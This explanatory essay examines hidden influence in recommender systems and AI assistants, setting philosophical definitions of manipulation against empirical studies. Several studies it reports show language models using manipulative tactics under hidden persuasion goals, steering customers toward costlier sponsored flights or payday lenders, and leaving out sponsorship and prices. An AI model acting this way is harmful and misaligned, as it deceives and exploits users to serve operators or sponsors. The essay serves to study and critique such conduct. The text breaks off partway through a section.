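# Hidden influence in recommender systems and AI assistants: can users tell when they are being manipulated, and does disclosure help?

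## What does a recommendation hide from the person who receives it?

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items (posts, products, videos, people) for a user, usually by predicting how the user will respond. YouTube, Amazon, Spotify and most social media use them. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a conversational system that uses a language model to answer questions, give advice or act for a user. Both kinds of system have an operator, the company or person who deploys the system and sets its instructions and goals.

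Recommender systems and AI assistants both reduce an enormous number of possibilities to a few, and people need something to do that. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out that a recommender can suggest items without a query, which matters for news because nobody can search for an event they have not heard of. However, the user sees the selection and very little of how it was made. Suppose a reader asks an online bookshop or an assistant for a novel and gets one crime story, with a friendly line saying that she might enjoy it. She may well enjoy it, but she cannot tell from the screen why this book was recommended or for whose benefit.

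### How a recommender system picks an item

Stray and colleagues, several of whom work on large commercial recommenders, describe a simplified design that many real systems share. It starts with a pool of items, which a news organisation may produce itself, a music service gets from publishers, and social media users post without prior review. Moderators and software remove items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the page, a fast, rough filter cuts the pool, which can contain billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A more precise model then scores each candidate. Many systems finally compare the top candidates with one another and reorder them so that no single source or topic fills the page.

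Scoring is where personalisation mostly happens. The score typically combines predictions of several different reactions, each multiplied by a weight. In the documentation for its "For You" feed, X (2026), formerly Twitter, lists fifteen predicted reactions, among them the probabilities that the user will like a post, reply to it, linger on it, follow its author, block its author or report it. The final score is a weighted sum:

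score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

Liking, reposting and sharing carry positive weights; blocking, muting and reporting carry negative ones.

The weights an operator gives to different reactions matter as much as the predictions about the user. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Brown (2026) reproduces an illustrative formula in which a like counts 1, a comment 3 and a share 10, with further terms for viewing time and deductions for things like clickbait. Suppose post A has a 30% chance of a like, 2% of a comment and 1% of a share, while post B has 10%, 10% and 5%. With the other terms equal, A scores 0.46 and B scores 0.90, so B ranks higher even though the user is three times as likely to like A. If the operator had set all three weights to 1, A would have won by 0.33 to 0.25. The predictions are the same in both cases, and only the operator's decision about which reactions to pursue,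 which engineers call the system's objective, has changed.

Most recommender objectives centre on some form of engagement. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour during normal use of a platform that people believe correlates with value, whether to the user, the platform or someone else.

After the page appears, the system logs what the user does, and the operator retrains the model on the log before the next round of recommendations, a cycle described in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022). Each round therefore affects the data used to train the model for the next, which is known as a feedback loop.

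Language models have begun to take over parts of this process. *Personal-Agent Mediated Recommendation with Cross-Platform User History* (2026) gave a language model the user's recent activity and fifty candidates that a conventional recommender had already ranked, then told it to reorder the candidates by what the user "will engage with next". That objective is written in plain English, but a user of such a platform would still have no occasion to read it.

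### How an assistant produces an answer

An assistant's answer depends on its training, which gives the model general knowledge and habits, and on everything the software gives the model when the user asks a question. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trains its models on conversations formatted as lists of messages. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public statement of how the company intends its models to behave, assigns each message a role. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person typing, and tool messages from programs such as a web search. The model uses all of these messages, but if a developer's instruction conflicts with the user's, the developer's takes priority within limits that OpenAI sets.

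The reader's request for a novel is therefore only one part of the text the model receives. A bookshop that builds an assistant on such a model might put an instruction to favour titles in stock ahead of her question. The software might add a note, saved from a conversation months ago, that she likes the sea, and then the text of three web pages from a search. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists memory and custom instructions among the parts of the product outside the model. The reader sees only a fluent paragraph about a harbour town.

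OpenAI's *Model Spec* says that users "may not be aware of any developer or system messages", and that their goals may differ from the developer's. Developers may themselves be unaware of system messages that OpenAI has added. A developer can also insert earlier "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but OpenAI shows users at most a summary, partly because the reasoning may contain content that breaks its policies and partly for competitive reasons. ChatGPT also drops some of the history of a very long conversation, and the user may not know which parts the model still has.

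Companies choose to hide some of what shapes a recommendation. Anthropic publishes the standing instructions for its Claude apps, and Lawfare contrasts this with other labs that keep theirs private. As Anthropic's *System Prompts* explains, those instructions provide information such as the current date and encourage certain formatting. Updates to them do not apply to the interface other companies use to build on Claude, so reading them would not show what a bookshop, for example, had told its own assistant.

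### What the screen leaves out

The most important thing a recommendation hides is the system's objective. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) observes that the large platforms run on proprietary infrastructure, so outsiders cannot access the logic that retrieves candidates or the models that rank them. X is a partial exception. It released code for its current feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Within days, Leibniz-HBI, a media research institute in Hamburg, noted in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the ranking weights appeared to be missing, along with information about the training data. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher there, added that earlier versions of the code had contained readable preferences for particular accounts, whereas any such preference would now be inside a trained model. X's documentation of May 2026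 accompanies a fuller release, which includes a small pre-trained model that outsiders can run, but it still gives the scoring formula without values for the weights. The arithmetic above shows how much the missing values leave undetermined.

Users can sometimes see who paid for what they are shown. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for US users of its free and cheapest plans. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads appear below the answer with a label that identifies them as sponsored, advertisers cannot alter the answer, and the company chooses among eligible ads using factors that include relevance and the advertisers' bids. *Invisible Influence* (Susser, 2019) describes a case from research on health apps in which the sponsorship was harder to see. When the Garmin Connect fitness app detected that a user had walked less than usual, it displayed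 a list of ten healthy work habits. One of the ten was an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme, but it looked like health advice.

A recommendation also hides the discarded alternatives. Our reader sees one title and cannot tell whether it ranked far above the next book or barely above it, or whether a filter removed a better book at the start. An assistant may not have a list of alternatives, because a language model can generate one title without scoring a catalogue.

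A recommendation also hides the personal data behind it. In 2018 some Black Netflix users reported that the films it suggested seemed tailored to their race. Brown treats this as an unintended effect, because a system built to find whatever predicts engagement can end up tracking race without being told to. Other groupings have no everyday name, such as people who recently bought a novelty sweater. For ads in ChatGPT, OpenAI offers an "About this ad" control that explains why a user is seeing one. When personalisation is on, the data used to choose ads can include past chats and memory.

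Users are often also subjects in experiments. Operators routinely run A/B tests, which show different versions of a system to different groups and compare the results, and holdback tests, which keep some users on the old version. Two people who ask for a novel on the same afternoon may get different titles only because they are in different groups. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* proposes that platforms run such comparisons for twelve months or more, publish the aggregated results, and disclose the internal metrics they use to judge the teams that design recommenders.

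Last, the screen doesn't show how earlier recommendations shaped what the user now likes. Someone at the bookshop could in principle look up the weights, the payment, the discarded titles, the data and the test group, but no log contains what the reader would enjoy today if the shop had shown her other books for the past two years.

### One title, four explanations

The system may have recommended the harbour novel because it suits the reader, whose history resembles those of people who finished and praised it. Or a publisher may have paid for the position.

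The book may also be there because it keeps her on the site. Suppose it is the first of eleven volumes, each ending on an unresolved death, and readers who start the series come back every week. A system that predicts return visits would rank it highly whether or not those readers were later glad they had spent the time. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, so a model trained on them learns what people react to more than what they would choose on reflection. Even with the public record, outsiders find it hard to distinguish serving users from retaining them. Around 2011–2012, YouTube switched from optimising mainly for clicks to optimising for watch time and session length. Gamba and colleagues give two accounts of the change. In one, clicks had rewarded misleading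 thumbnails, and watch time was a better sign that a video was worth watching. In the other, longer sessions meant more advertising. Both can be true, as they say, but the accounts imply different answers about whose interests the change primarily served.

Finally, past suggestions may have formed the taste that the book now matches. Perhaps the shop promoted crime fiction heavily when the reader opened her account, she bought some, and she grew fond of it. The shop now correctly predicts that she will like another crime story, partly because it helped create that taste. A system can also misjudge tastes that stay fixed. Krauth and colleagues imagine one viewer who likes drama and horror and another who likes drama and science fiction. If a system happens to show both of them dramas first, both rate the dramas highly, so it keeps showing them dramas and wrongly infers that they have the same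 preferences.

An *ambiguous recommendation* looks the same to the user whether it is based on real information, a sponsor's interest or the system's own earlier influence. A user who reads a recommended book and enjoys it still cannot tell why it was recommended, because enjoyment is compatible with all three explanations. All three can also be true at once. For example, a publisher may pay to promote a crime novel to readers who the system predicts will enjoy it and whose taste for crime fiction began with an earlier promotion.

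One of Brown's hypothetical cases shows what can happen when people settle on one explanation anyway. Farah, who thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim, notices that her feed is full of material for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative, so she limits contact with her conservative relatives. The real cause may be that she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with a large Muslim population, in which case she has drawn a false conclusion about herself and acted on it.

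The operator faces a similar problem. Brown lists six possible explanations for why a user stops scrolling while a video plays for twelve seconds. For example, the user may have enjoyed the video and want more, or it may have caught their eye even though they think such videos are a waste of time. They may also have watched in irritation, or looked up because their spouse was talking. If the log records only the twelve seconds, the operator cannot use it to tell which explanation is correct.

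### Influence, persuasion, nudges and dark patterns

All four explanations involve influence. *Measuring Automated Influence* (Susser and Grimaldi, 2021) defines influence as intervening to change a person's beliefs, desires, emotions or behaviour, and treats it as neither good nor bad in itself. It is hard to see how anyone could recommend a book without it. Influence is hidden when the person does not see that it is happening, how it works or what it is for.

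Ordinary persuasion offers reasons that a person can weigh. The bookshop quotes a review, and the reader decides how much weight to give it. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a way of presenting options that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or much altering anyone's economic incentives, and Susser and Grimaldi adopt this definition. Thaler and Sunstein's well-known example is a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level. Putting one novel at the top of the page is also a nudge. Susser asks what happens if the cafeteria rearranges itself for every person who walks in. Websites commonly do this, though it would be impractical with physical shelves. Visitors to an ordinary cafeteria all see the same arrangement and can discuss it.

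A dark pattern is a design that leads users into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that adds a second book to a reader's basket unless she notices and clears it. Susser and Grimaldi treat dark patterns as one kind of digital nudge, so the form of a technique does not distinguish benign nudges from bad ones. None of these terms defines when influence becomes manipulation, which is roughly influence that bypasses a person's judgment.

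Concealment alone does not establish harm. Susser worries about invisible influence, but also explains that designers aim for invisibility because people want to attend to what they are doing and not to the tool, as a carpenter attends to the nail and not the hammer. A bookshop that displayed every candidate book with its fifteen predicted reactions would be useless to most readers. Random suggestions would end the feedback loop, but Krauth and colleagues reject them because they would make the recommendations unacceptably worse. Spam filtering is perhaps the clearest case of useful hidden sorting. Few people see how their mail provider scores a message, and inboxes improved substantially as filtering developed. Gamba and colleagues also report a loss, however, because outsiders' organised capacity to contest how filtering works collapsed over the same period. The ticked box on the order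 page, by contrast, is visible and still leads the reader to buy a book she did not ask for.

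## When does hidden influence count as manipulation?

Philosophers disagree about whether influence has to be hidden to be manipulative, and about what other conditions it must meet. So whether a feed or chatbot manipulates its users can depend on the definition used.

### Manipulation as hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the best-known definition for online systems. The short version is "manipulation is hidden influence". In the full version, a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Some of these weaknesses are biases most people share, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, and others are personal, such as a fear or a money problem. Influence is covert if the target is not conscious of it and could not easily discover it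 by trying to work out what was affecting her decision.

On this view, persuasion and coercion are both open, since people usually know when someone is arguing with them or threatening them. Lying is one form of manipulation, but a manipulator can also influence people's desires and emotions without saying anything false.

Susser and colleagues give an example in which targeting makes an advertisement manipulative. An advertisement with a doctor's contact details, shown to visitors to a health website, is unlikely to manipulate anyone. But they would condemn it as manipulative if the doctor were a psychiatrist and the advertiser showed the same details only to people it suspected of being depressed, at the times of day when it thought they felt worst.

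The bookshop's pre-ticked box can also fit the definition, because it works only on readers who overlook it. If a reader spots the box and clears it, Susser and colleagues would say the shop tried to manipulate her and failed.

### Manipulation as careless influence

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that influence can be hidden or manipulative without being both. His example of hidden influence that isn't manipulative is a nurse who assists in an operation. The patient doesn't notice the nurse's influence, but the nurse isn't manipulating anyone or trying to hide anything.

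For the second half, Klenk borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, knowing that this will make her feel extremely guilty, and she cancels. Janice may see what he is doing. Klenk adds an online case. Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She had not planned on having children or given the subject much thought. She recognises the targeting and tries to ignore it, but she begins to wonder whether she should have children after all.

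Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, whether it happens depends on whether the target notices. If a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, then no manipulation took place, even though the salesman did exactly what he would have done to a buyer who didn't notice. Klenk thinks the verdict should depend on the salesman. He also worries that the hidden-influence view makes it too easy for governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators.

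Part of this dispute is about whether "manipulate" describes an attempt or a success. Klenk accepts that defining manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence would answer the salesman objection. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who seem to manipulate openly are usually trying to hide their strategy and failing, which may be true of many salesmen. But the definition would still not cover Janice's father, who isn't trying to hide anything.

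By Klenk's own definition, a person acts manipulatively if he aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method shows her any reasons she may have for doing so. He may still care a great deal about whether those reasons exist. For example, a parent may know that a child has excellent reasons to do as she is told, but choose a method only because it works. Klenk also counts notifications from Headspace, a meditation app, as manipulative if the designers send them to increase use of the app without regard to whether they help anyone see a reason to meditate.

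This definition is broad, and Klenk acknowledges that a great deal of ordinary selling meets it. He accepts this because he doesn't treat "manipulative" as a criticism in itself. But a user who learns that a feed is manipulative in his sense still has to find out whether anything is wrong with it.

### Manipulation as inducing faulty states of mind

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires, emotions or attention fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. Iago manipulates Othello in this sense when he gives him false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions.

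Noggle's definition requires a decision about whose standards apply. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), he places his 1996 paper among the views that use the influencer's own standards. Janice's father sincerely thinks she ought to feel guilty, so by his standards her guilt is not faulty and he has not manipulated her. Other philosophers ask whether the state of mind is in fact faulty, and they could conclude that he did manipulate her.

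Nagging is a further difficulty because it wears people down without misleading them. Noggle tries to cover it with the more recent "Mistake Account" (2025), which treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty state of mind or a choice against the person's own better judgment.

### Can a system manipulate if it only optimises a number?

These definitions were made for people. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask how such definitions might apply to software that behaves manipulatively although nobody designed it to. They identify four axes on which definitions differ (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) but don't settle on one definition.

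A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can draw this as a diagram with arrows from the system's decisions to the user's state of mind, and from there to the reward. In the bookshop, recommending the first volume of a crime series makes a reader curious about the unresolved death, so she comes back, which counts as a success. A system may never act on such an incentive, for example because it has too little data. A later section covers whether real systems learn to do so.

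*Intent* is harder to apply. Training adjusts the bookshop's ranking model until its scores predict return visits well, and the model doesn't need a view of the reader for that. Carroll and colleagues therefore use a minimal definition, under which a system intends an effect if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They add that this implies nothing about whether machines have minds, and that designers remain responsible for what they build.

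They discuss several ways to test for intent in this sense. Roughly, under Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner's definition, a system intended an action if it performed the action and had alternatives, none of them better according to its own model of the world and its own objective. That is difficult to check when the system's model of the world, if it has one, is encoded in millions of numbers. Zachary Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently, which suggests an experiment. Suppose cliffhangers stopped bringing readers back to the bookshop. If the system then stopped promoting them, it had been promoting them because of their effect on readers; otherwise, something else explained the pattern.

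A positive result would still not show that the system represents readers as people with weaknesses to exploit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several positions on whether such a system can manipulate:

- Manipulation requires no intention, so the system can manipulate.
- Manipulation requires intention, so it cannot.
- The system manipulates only in a looser sense, or exerts "manipulation-like" influence.
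- Manipulation is a lack of concern for how one's influence works, and software can show that lack.
- The system is manipulative if its designers did not take enough care to prevent manipulative ways of dealing with users.

The second position is hard to maintain even when applied to people. The encyclopedia describes the philosopher Kate Manne's example of a woman who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. She seems to be manipulating them into feeling guilty without consciously intending to. Small children also manipulate without elaborate plans. A strict intention requirement would also let a company avoid the charge of manipulation by having software find a technique that its staff would have been ashamed to choose.

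*Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) classes Noggle's 1996 definition as "influencer-centered", which makes it especially hard to apply to a ranking model. The model has no standards for what readers should believe or feel, so it cannot try to make them fall short of those standards. Only the people who run it can. Klenk's account has nearly the opposite problem. In 2021 he suggested that most AI systems may be unable to aim at revealing reasons because they don't grasp what a reason is, which would make it hard for them to influence anyone *without* manipulating. This still seems true of ranking models, but it is less convincing for today's assistants, which readily give reasons and can be instructed to do so by an operator.

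People who test AI models often avoid the question of intention by judging the output. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) calls an output manipulative if it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. This definition doesn't mention intention, so a tester can apply it to a transcript. Carroll and colleagues point out a problem with leaving intention out. A system that tries things at random while it learns might make one covert and harmful recommendation by accident, and it seems too quick to call that manipulation.

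The other two axes, *covertness* and *harm*, are also hard to assess. Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Asking her is an unreliable measure, partly because people tend to say yes when a researcher suggests that something influenced them. Assessing harm requires a judgment about which changes are bad. Software that chooses the order of maths exercises, for example, is supposed to change what students believe.

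### Harm to the decision and harm from the decision

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) separates two kinds of harm. *Process harm* is the damage manipulation does to a person's ability to think a decision through, and by the paper's definition, all manipulation involves it. *Outcome harm* occurs only if the manipulation changes what the person believes or does in a way that is bad for them.

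Influence can respect a person's judgment and still lead to a harmful outcome. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who follows sound advice to give a child a nutritious meal, without any way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Influence can also fail to respect a person's judgment without a harmful outcome, as when a bookshop assistant secretly favours a paying publisher and the reader loves the book.

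The shop may still have wronged this reader. Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms people even when it leads them towards goals they chose for themselves, because it leaves them unable to understand their own behaviour. They ask us to imagine someone who has fought a bad habit all his life, until one day it disappears without explanation. He would be glad, but he might also be confused and suspicious. They also quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even though a decorator might do it better.

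Whether or not the reader regrets buying the harbour novel, she mistakenly thinks she chose it on disinterested advice. Her enjoyment is good evidence about the book but not about the advice, and it may lead her to trust the assistant more next time, when the publisher's best offering is a worse book. She might also have refused the arrangement if anyone had asked her.

Some philosophers doubt that the shop damaged the reader's autonomy, her capacity to make her own decisions. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply to Susser and colleagues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy needs evidence of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related argument from Sarah Buss that manipulators normally leave the choice to their targets, and that courtship involves a good deal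 of manipulation that people would not want to give up. These are good reasons not to assume a loss of autonomy, but the reader can have a different complaint. Massimo Renzo, whom the encyclopedia also discusses, holds that a manipulator wrongs people by using their own reasoning as a tool for his ends, which the shop did to the reader even if she remained autonomous.

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, measured the two kinds of harm separately in nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to the language model Gemini 3 Pro about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, while a comparison group read information cards that also leaned one way. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one version they also told it to use specific manipulative tactics,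 while in the other they named no tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

The researchers then counted eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and false urgency, in the conversations about public policy. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies with instructions to use them and in 8.8% with only the hidden goal. Both versions changed people's views on policy more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. On investments, the version with explicit instructions strengthened existing beliefs more often. A company that checked only whether users' opinions had changed would therefore have missed most of the difference in how the model treated them.

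### Three cases

The imaginary bookshop has three relevant features. First, its home page ranks books by predicted return visits, which puts the eleven-volume crime series at the top. Second, its assistant has a hidden instruction to favour one publisher, and it recommends that publisher's harbour novel to a reader who asks for a good book about the sea. Third, after eleven at night, its audiobook app stops at the end of a chapter unless the listener presses play, a rule the reader has never noticed. The designers chose this default because they know most people won't bother to press play and will be glad of the sleep.

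The table applies the three philosophical definitions and a fourth from *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users. The paper defines manipulation as exploiting how people think or feel in ways that mainly serve the goals of the system or its designer rather than the user's reflective interests.

| | Susser and colleagues | Klenk | Noggle, 1996 | *Responsible Personalisation* |
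|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed ranked by return visits | Only if someone means to exploit a weakness | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if readers would on reflection prefer otherwise |
| Assistant favouring a sponsor | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Helpful hidden default | Probably, but perhaps justified | Yes, but not necessarily wrong | Probably not | No |

The definitions lead to different verdicts on the feed because its effect may be unplanned. The shop wants return visits. If its engineers noticed that readers struggle to leave a death unresolved and kept the ranking for that reason, the feed meets Susser and colleagues' requirement of intentional exploitation. If the pattern exists only inside a trained model, it may not. Klenk can call the feed manipulative either way, since the shop would use whatever ranking brought people back, whether or not it showed them a reason to read the book. For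 the feed to count under Noggle's definition, the shop would have to be trying to draw readers' attention to something it considers unimportant, and it probably has no opinion on whether that thing is important.

The accounts come closest to agreeing about the sponsored assistant. Susser and colleagues compare advertisements that imitate ordinary content to a Trojan horse, and the assistant's answer similarly presents advertising as ordinary conversation. Noggle can point to the reader's false belief that the advice is impartial. Klenk's verdict depends on the shop's instructions. If the shop tells the assistant to recommend the publisher's books only where it can give accurate reasons that suit the request, then the shop cares whether its method reveals reasons. Klenk's definition may not count this as manipulation, although the reader still doesn't know that better books were never considered.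 If the shop instead labels the sponsorship clearly but has the assistant play on the reader's loneliness, Klenk would still object, while Susser and colleagues would have less reason to.

Susser and colleagues discuss a case similar to the default, a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level. They call this "plausibly manipulative" because it relies on a bias and tries to work outside people's awareness, but they add that a greater benefit might justify it. Klenk says much the same of well-meaning designers who pick a method because it is effective. Noggle's definition seems to clear the app of manipulation, since the listener acquires no false belief or unsuitable emotion. *Responsible Personalisation* also clears it, because the default serves her interests. That result is attractive, but it requires trusting the designers' judgment of her interests.

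### Does every interface manipulate?

The obvious objection to the hidden-influence view is that every interface hides something. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that experts often describe manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's "full awareness or understanding". Read literally, this description covers almost every recommendation, because hardly anyone fully understands how a feed is ranked.

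However, Susser and colleagues' full definition is narrower than their slogan. It excludes a spam filter, which hides its scoring but doesn't exploit a weakness in anyone's decision-making, and Klenk's nurse, who isn't trying to steer a decision. But it is hard to say what counts as exploiting a weakness. If the cafeteria does so by putting salad at eye level, any website that puts one item at the top of a page seems to do so too, and something has to go there.

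The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that influence can be manipulative even when some influence is inevitable. On a crowded underground train, passengers inevitably bump into one another. Jones uses this as cover to push a rival job candidate out of the door just as it closes, so that he will be late for his interview. Jones isn't excused because some bumping was unavoidable, since he bumped the man for a purpose of his own. Similarly, a bookshop has to put some book first, but it doesn't have to sell that position and present the result as advice.

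This suggests that hidden influence counts as manipulation when its purpose is concealed. Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield, both discussed in the encyclopedia, hold versions of this view. Belohrad says that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. People know what a spam filter is for, even if they don't know how it works, but the reader who asks for a book about the sea does not know that the assistant's task includes selling one publisher's stock. The night-time default falls between the two, because the designers haven't announced its purpose but have little reason to hide it. Alan Strudler describes manipulation as influence that has its effect only because the target is unaware of how it works. This suggests a practical test, which is whether the influence would still have its effect if the target knew about it. A listener who learned about the default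 might well keep it, but a reader who learned about the sponsor would probably look at other books.

Mondragón Briseño's *Hidden Intentions Behind Recommender Systems* (2024) made a version of this comparison using a simulated book recommender. The simulated users' preferences changed by 9.79% when the recommender covertly prioritised certain books, by 4.01% when the users were aware of its purpose, and by 2.58% when it prioritised nothing. The researcher had to specify how the simulated users would respond to awareness, so the figures illustrate how someone might measure the effect of a concealed purpose but are not evidence about real readers.

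The sponsored answer differs from the spam filter because its purpose is concealed, but concealment cannot define all manipulation. Some manipulators are open about their purpose, such as a teenager who nags for a new phone. Whitfield replies that manipulators need only be able to deny their intentions plausibly, but according to the encyclopedia, nagging probably doesn't require even that.

Engagement-ranked feeds raise the same difficulty, because many users already suspect what the ranking is for. Klenk describes Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter's algorithm favours posts that stir up emotion. She knows that the more radical accounts she follows are trying to provoke her, but she still comes away more resentful of the media and the left. Klenk counts her as manipulated, even though a notice explaining the feed's purpose would only repeat what she already believes.

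## Where does outside influence enter an AI assistant's answer?

The company that runs an AI assistant, an advertiser or the writer of a web page may influence the assistant's answer. The user usually gets one answer in one voice, and it reads as a similar fluent paragraph whoever influenced it. Marianne suspected that Twitter's algorithm favoured provocative posts, but she could at least see that her feed consisted of separate posts by different people.

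### One voice instead of a list

Suppose the bookshop's website shows our reader ten novels about the sea. The shop chose the order, and a publisher may have paid for the top position, but she can scroll past that book and see that the fourth one costs half as much. The blurbs come from ten publishers and the reviews from other customers, so no single party controls everything she reads. If the shop labels the paid position, she knows which book the label applies to.

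When an assistant recommends only one book, the same model picks the harbour novel, chooses which of its qualities to mention and writes the argument for buying it. Every sentence can be true, but the answer might praise the prose and omit the price, or compare the novel with a duller book instead of a better one. The answer leaves out the other nine novels, so nothing prompts the reader to ask why the assistant passed over them.

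A user can ask an assistant follow-up questions, which a list doesn't allow, and a good assistant will give her alternatives and drawbacks. But those replies come from the same model under the same instructions. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, an essay on advertising in chatbots, raises the same worry about politics, where an answer might depend on which party had paid the company. A user could hardly tell from one answer, because any short answer on a disputed issue has to emphasise some points over others.

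### Instructions from the operator

An operator can influence an answer most directly by writing an instruction that the user never sees. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 language models behave when such an instruction conflicts with the user's interests.

Each model acted as the assistant on a flight-booking website. Its instructions named three sponsoring airlines and suggested favouring them. In one version, the model was to "try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners". A customer then asked for a flight to Mumbai, and the model could choose between an ordinary flight costing $500 to $699 and a sponsored one costing $1,200 to $1,500. Wu and colleagues deliberately worded the instruction as a suggestion, so a model could recommend the cheaper flight without disobeying.

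Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, Qwen-3 Next in 70%, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Rewording the instruction made no significant difference. A travel site could therefore change how often it steers customers towards sponsors by switching to another company's model, without changing its instructions.

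On average, the models also recommended the sponsored flight to more of the customers whom the prompt presented as well off, such as a neurosurgeon (64.1%), than of those it presented as disadvantaged, such as a fast-food worker (48.6%). Some of the gap may reflect the reason for the trip, since the well-off customers mostly wanted to fly for holidays, concerts or visits to friends, while the others had urgent problems with a landlord, a job or a relative's care.

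A follow-up experiment gave the models exact figures for the customer's wealth, from $400 to $200,000, and for the site's commission, which was 1%, 10% or 20%. Wu and colleagues then fitted this formula to each model's choices:

P(recommends sponsored flight) = σ(α + β × (cₙ − cₛ)/w + γ × r × cₛ)

Here cₙ and cₛ are the prices of the ordinary and sponsored flights, w is the customer's wealth, r is the commission rate, and σ turns any number into a probability. The baseline α measures how readily a model recommends the sponsored flight in general, β measures how much the extra cost to the customer reduces that tendency, and γ measures how much the commission increases it. An extra $700 is 70% of the wealth of someone with $1,000 but only 0.35% of the wealth of someone with $200,000, so a model with a high β is less likely to recommend the sponsored flight to the poorer customer.

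Most models responded to the customer's side of this trade-off, but fewer responded consistently to the commission. On a comparable scale, Gemini 3 Pro's response to the customer's side (β) was 2.57 and its response to the commission (γ) was 0.01. Most models had a high baseline, so they favoured the sponsor largely because the operator had asked, even when the commission was small. When the customer could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the more expensive one 21.4% of the time on average.

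Telling a model to put the customer first helped in many cases, but not reliably. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when instructed to act only in the customer's best interests. A well-meaning operator would therefore have to test the model's recommendations as well as write the instruction.

Another experiment showed how an AI assistant can steer a customer without saying anything false. The customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, and Wu and colleagues checked whether the model brought up a sponsored one anyway. Every model sometimes did, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, but of the answers that mentioned the sponsored flight, 21% on average left out prices and 65% left out the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus, one of the models that recommended the sponsored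 flight least often in the main test, left out the sponsorship 98% of the time. The instructions didn't ask for disclosure, so an operator who wanted it might get it by adding a sentence to them.

Wu and colleagues told ten models to promote two high-cost payday lenders when the models judged it necessary for the user's benefit. They then tested the models with users who couldn't pay the rent or afford a brother's insulin. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the lenders at most 1% of the time, while each of the other nine did so at least 60% of the time. The condition about the user's benefit evidently did little to protect users.

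These experiments involved no real customers and covered models from 2025 and earlier. Wu and colleagues found that larger models treated customers better in the Claude, Gemini and GPT families but worse in the other four, so we can't predict from general progress in AI whether newer models will do better or worse.

### Promotional text that the model reads

Outside influence can also reach an answer when the model has no instruction to favour a sponsor. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, led by Mahmud Omar and Girish Nadkarni, gave 12 AI models 33 clinical cases written by physicians. In some runs, they placed a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement immediately before the case, leaving the patient's details and the treatment options unchanged. Their paper, *Ad-verse Effects*, appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* on 11 November 2026.

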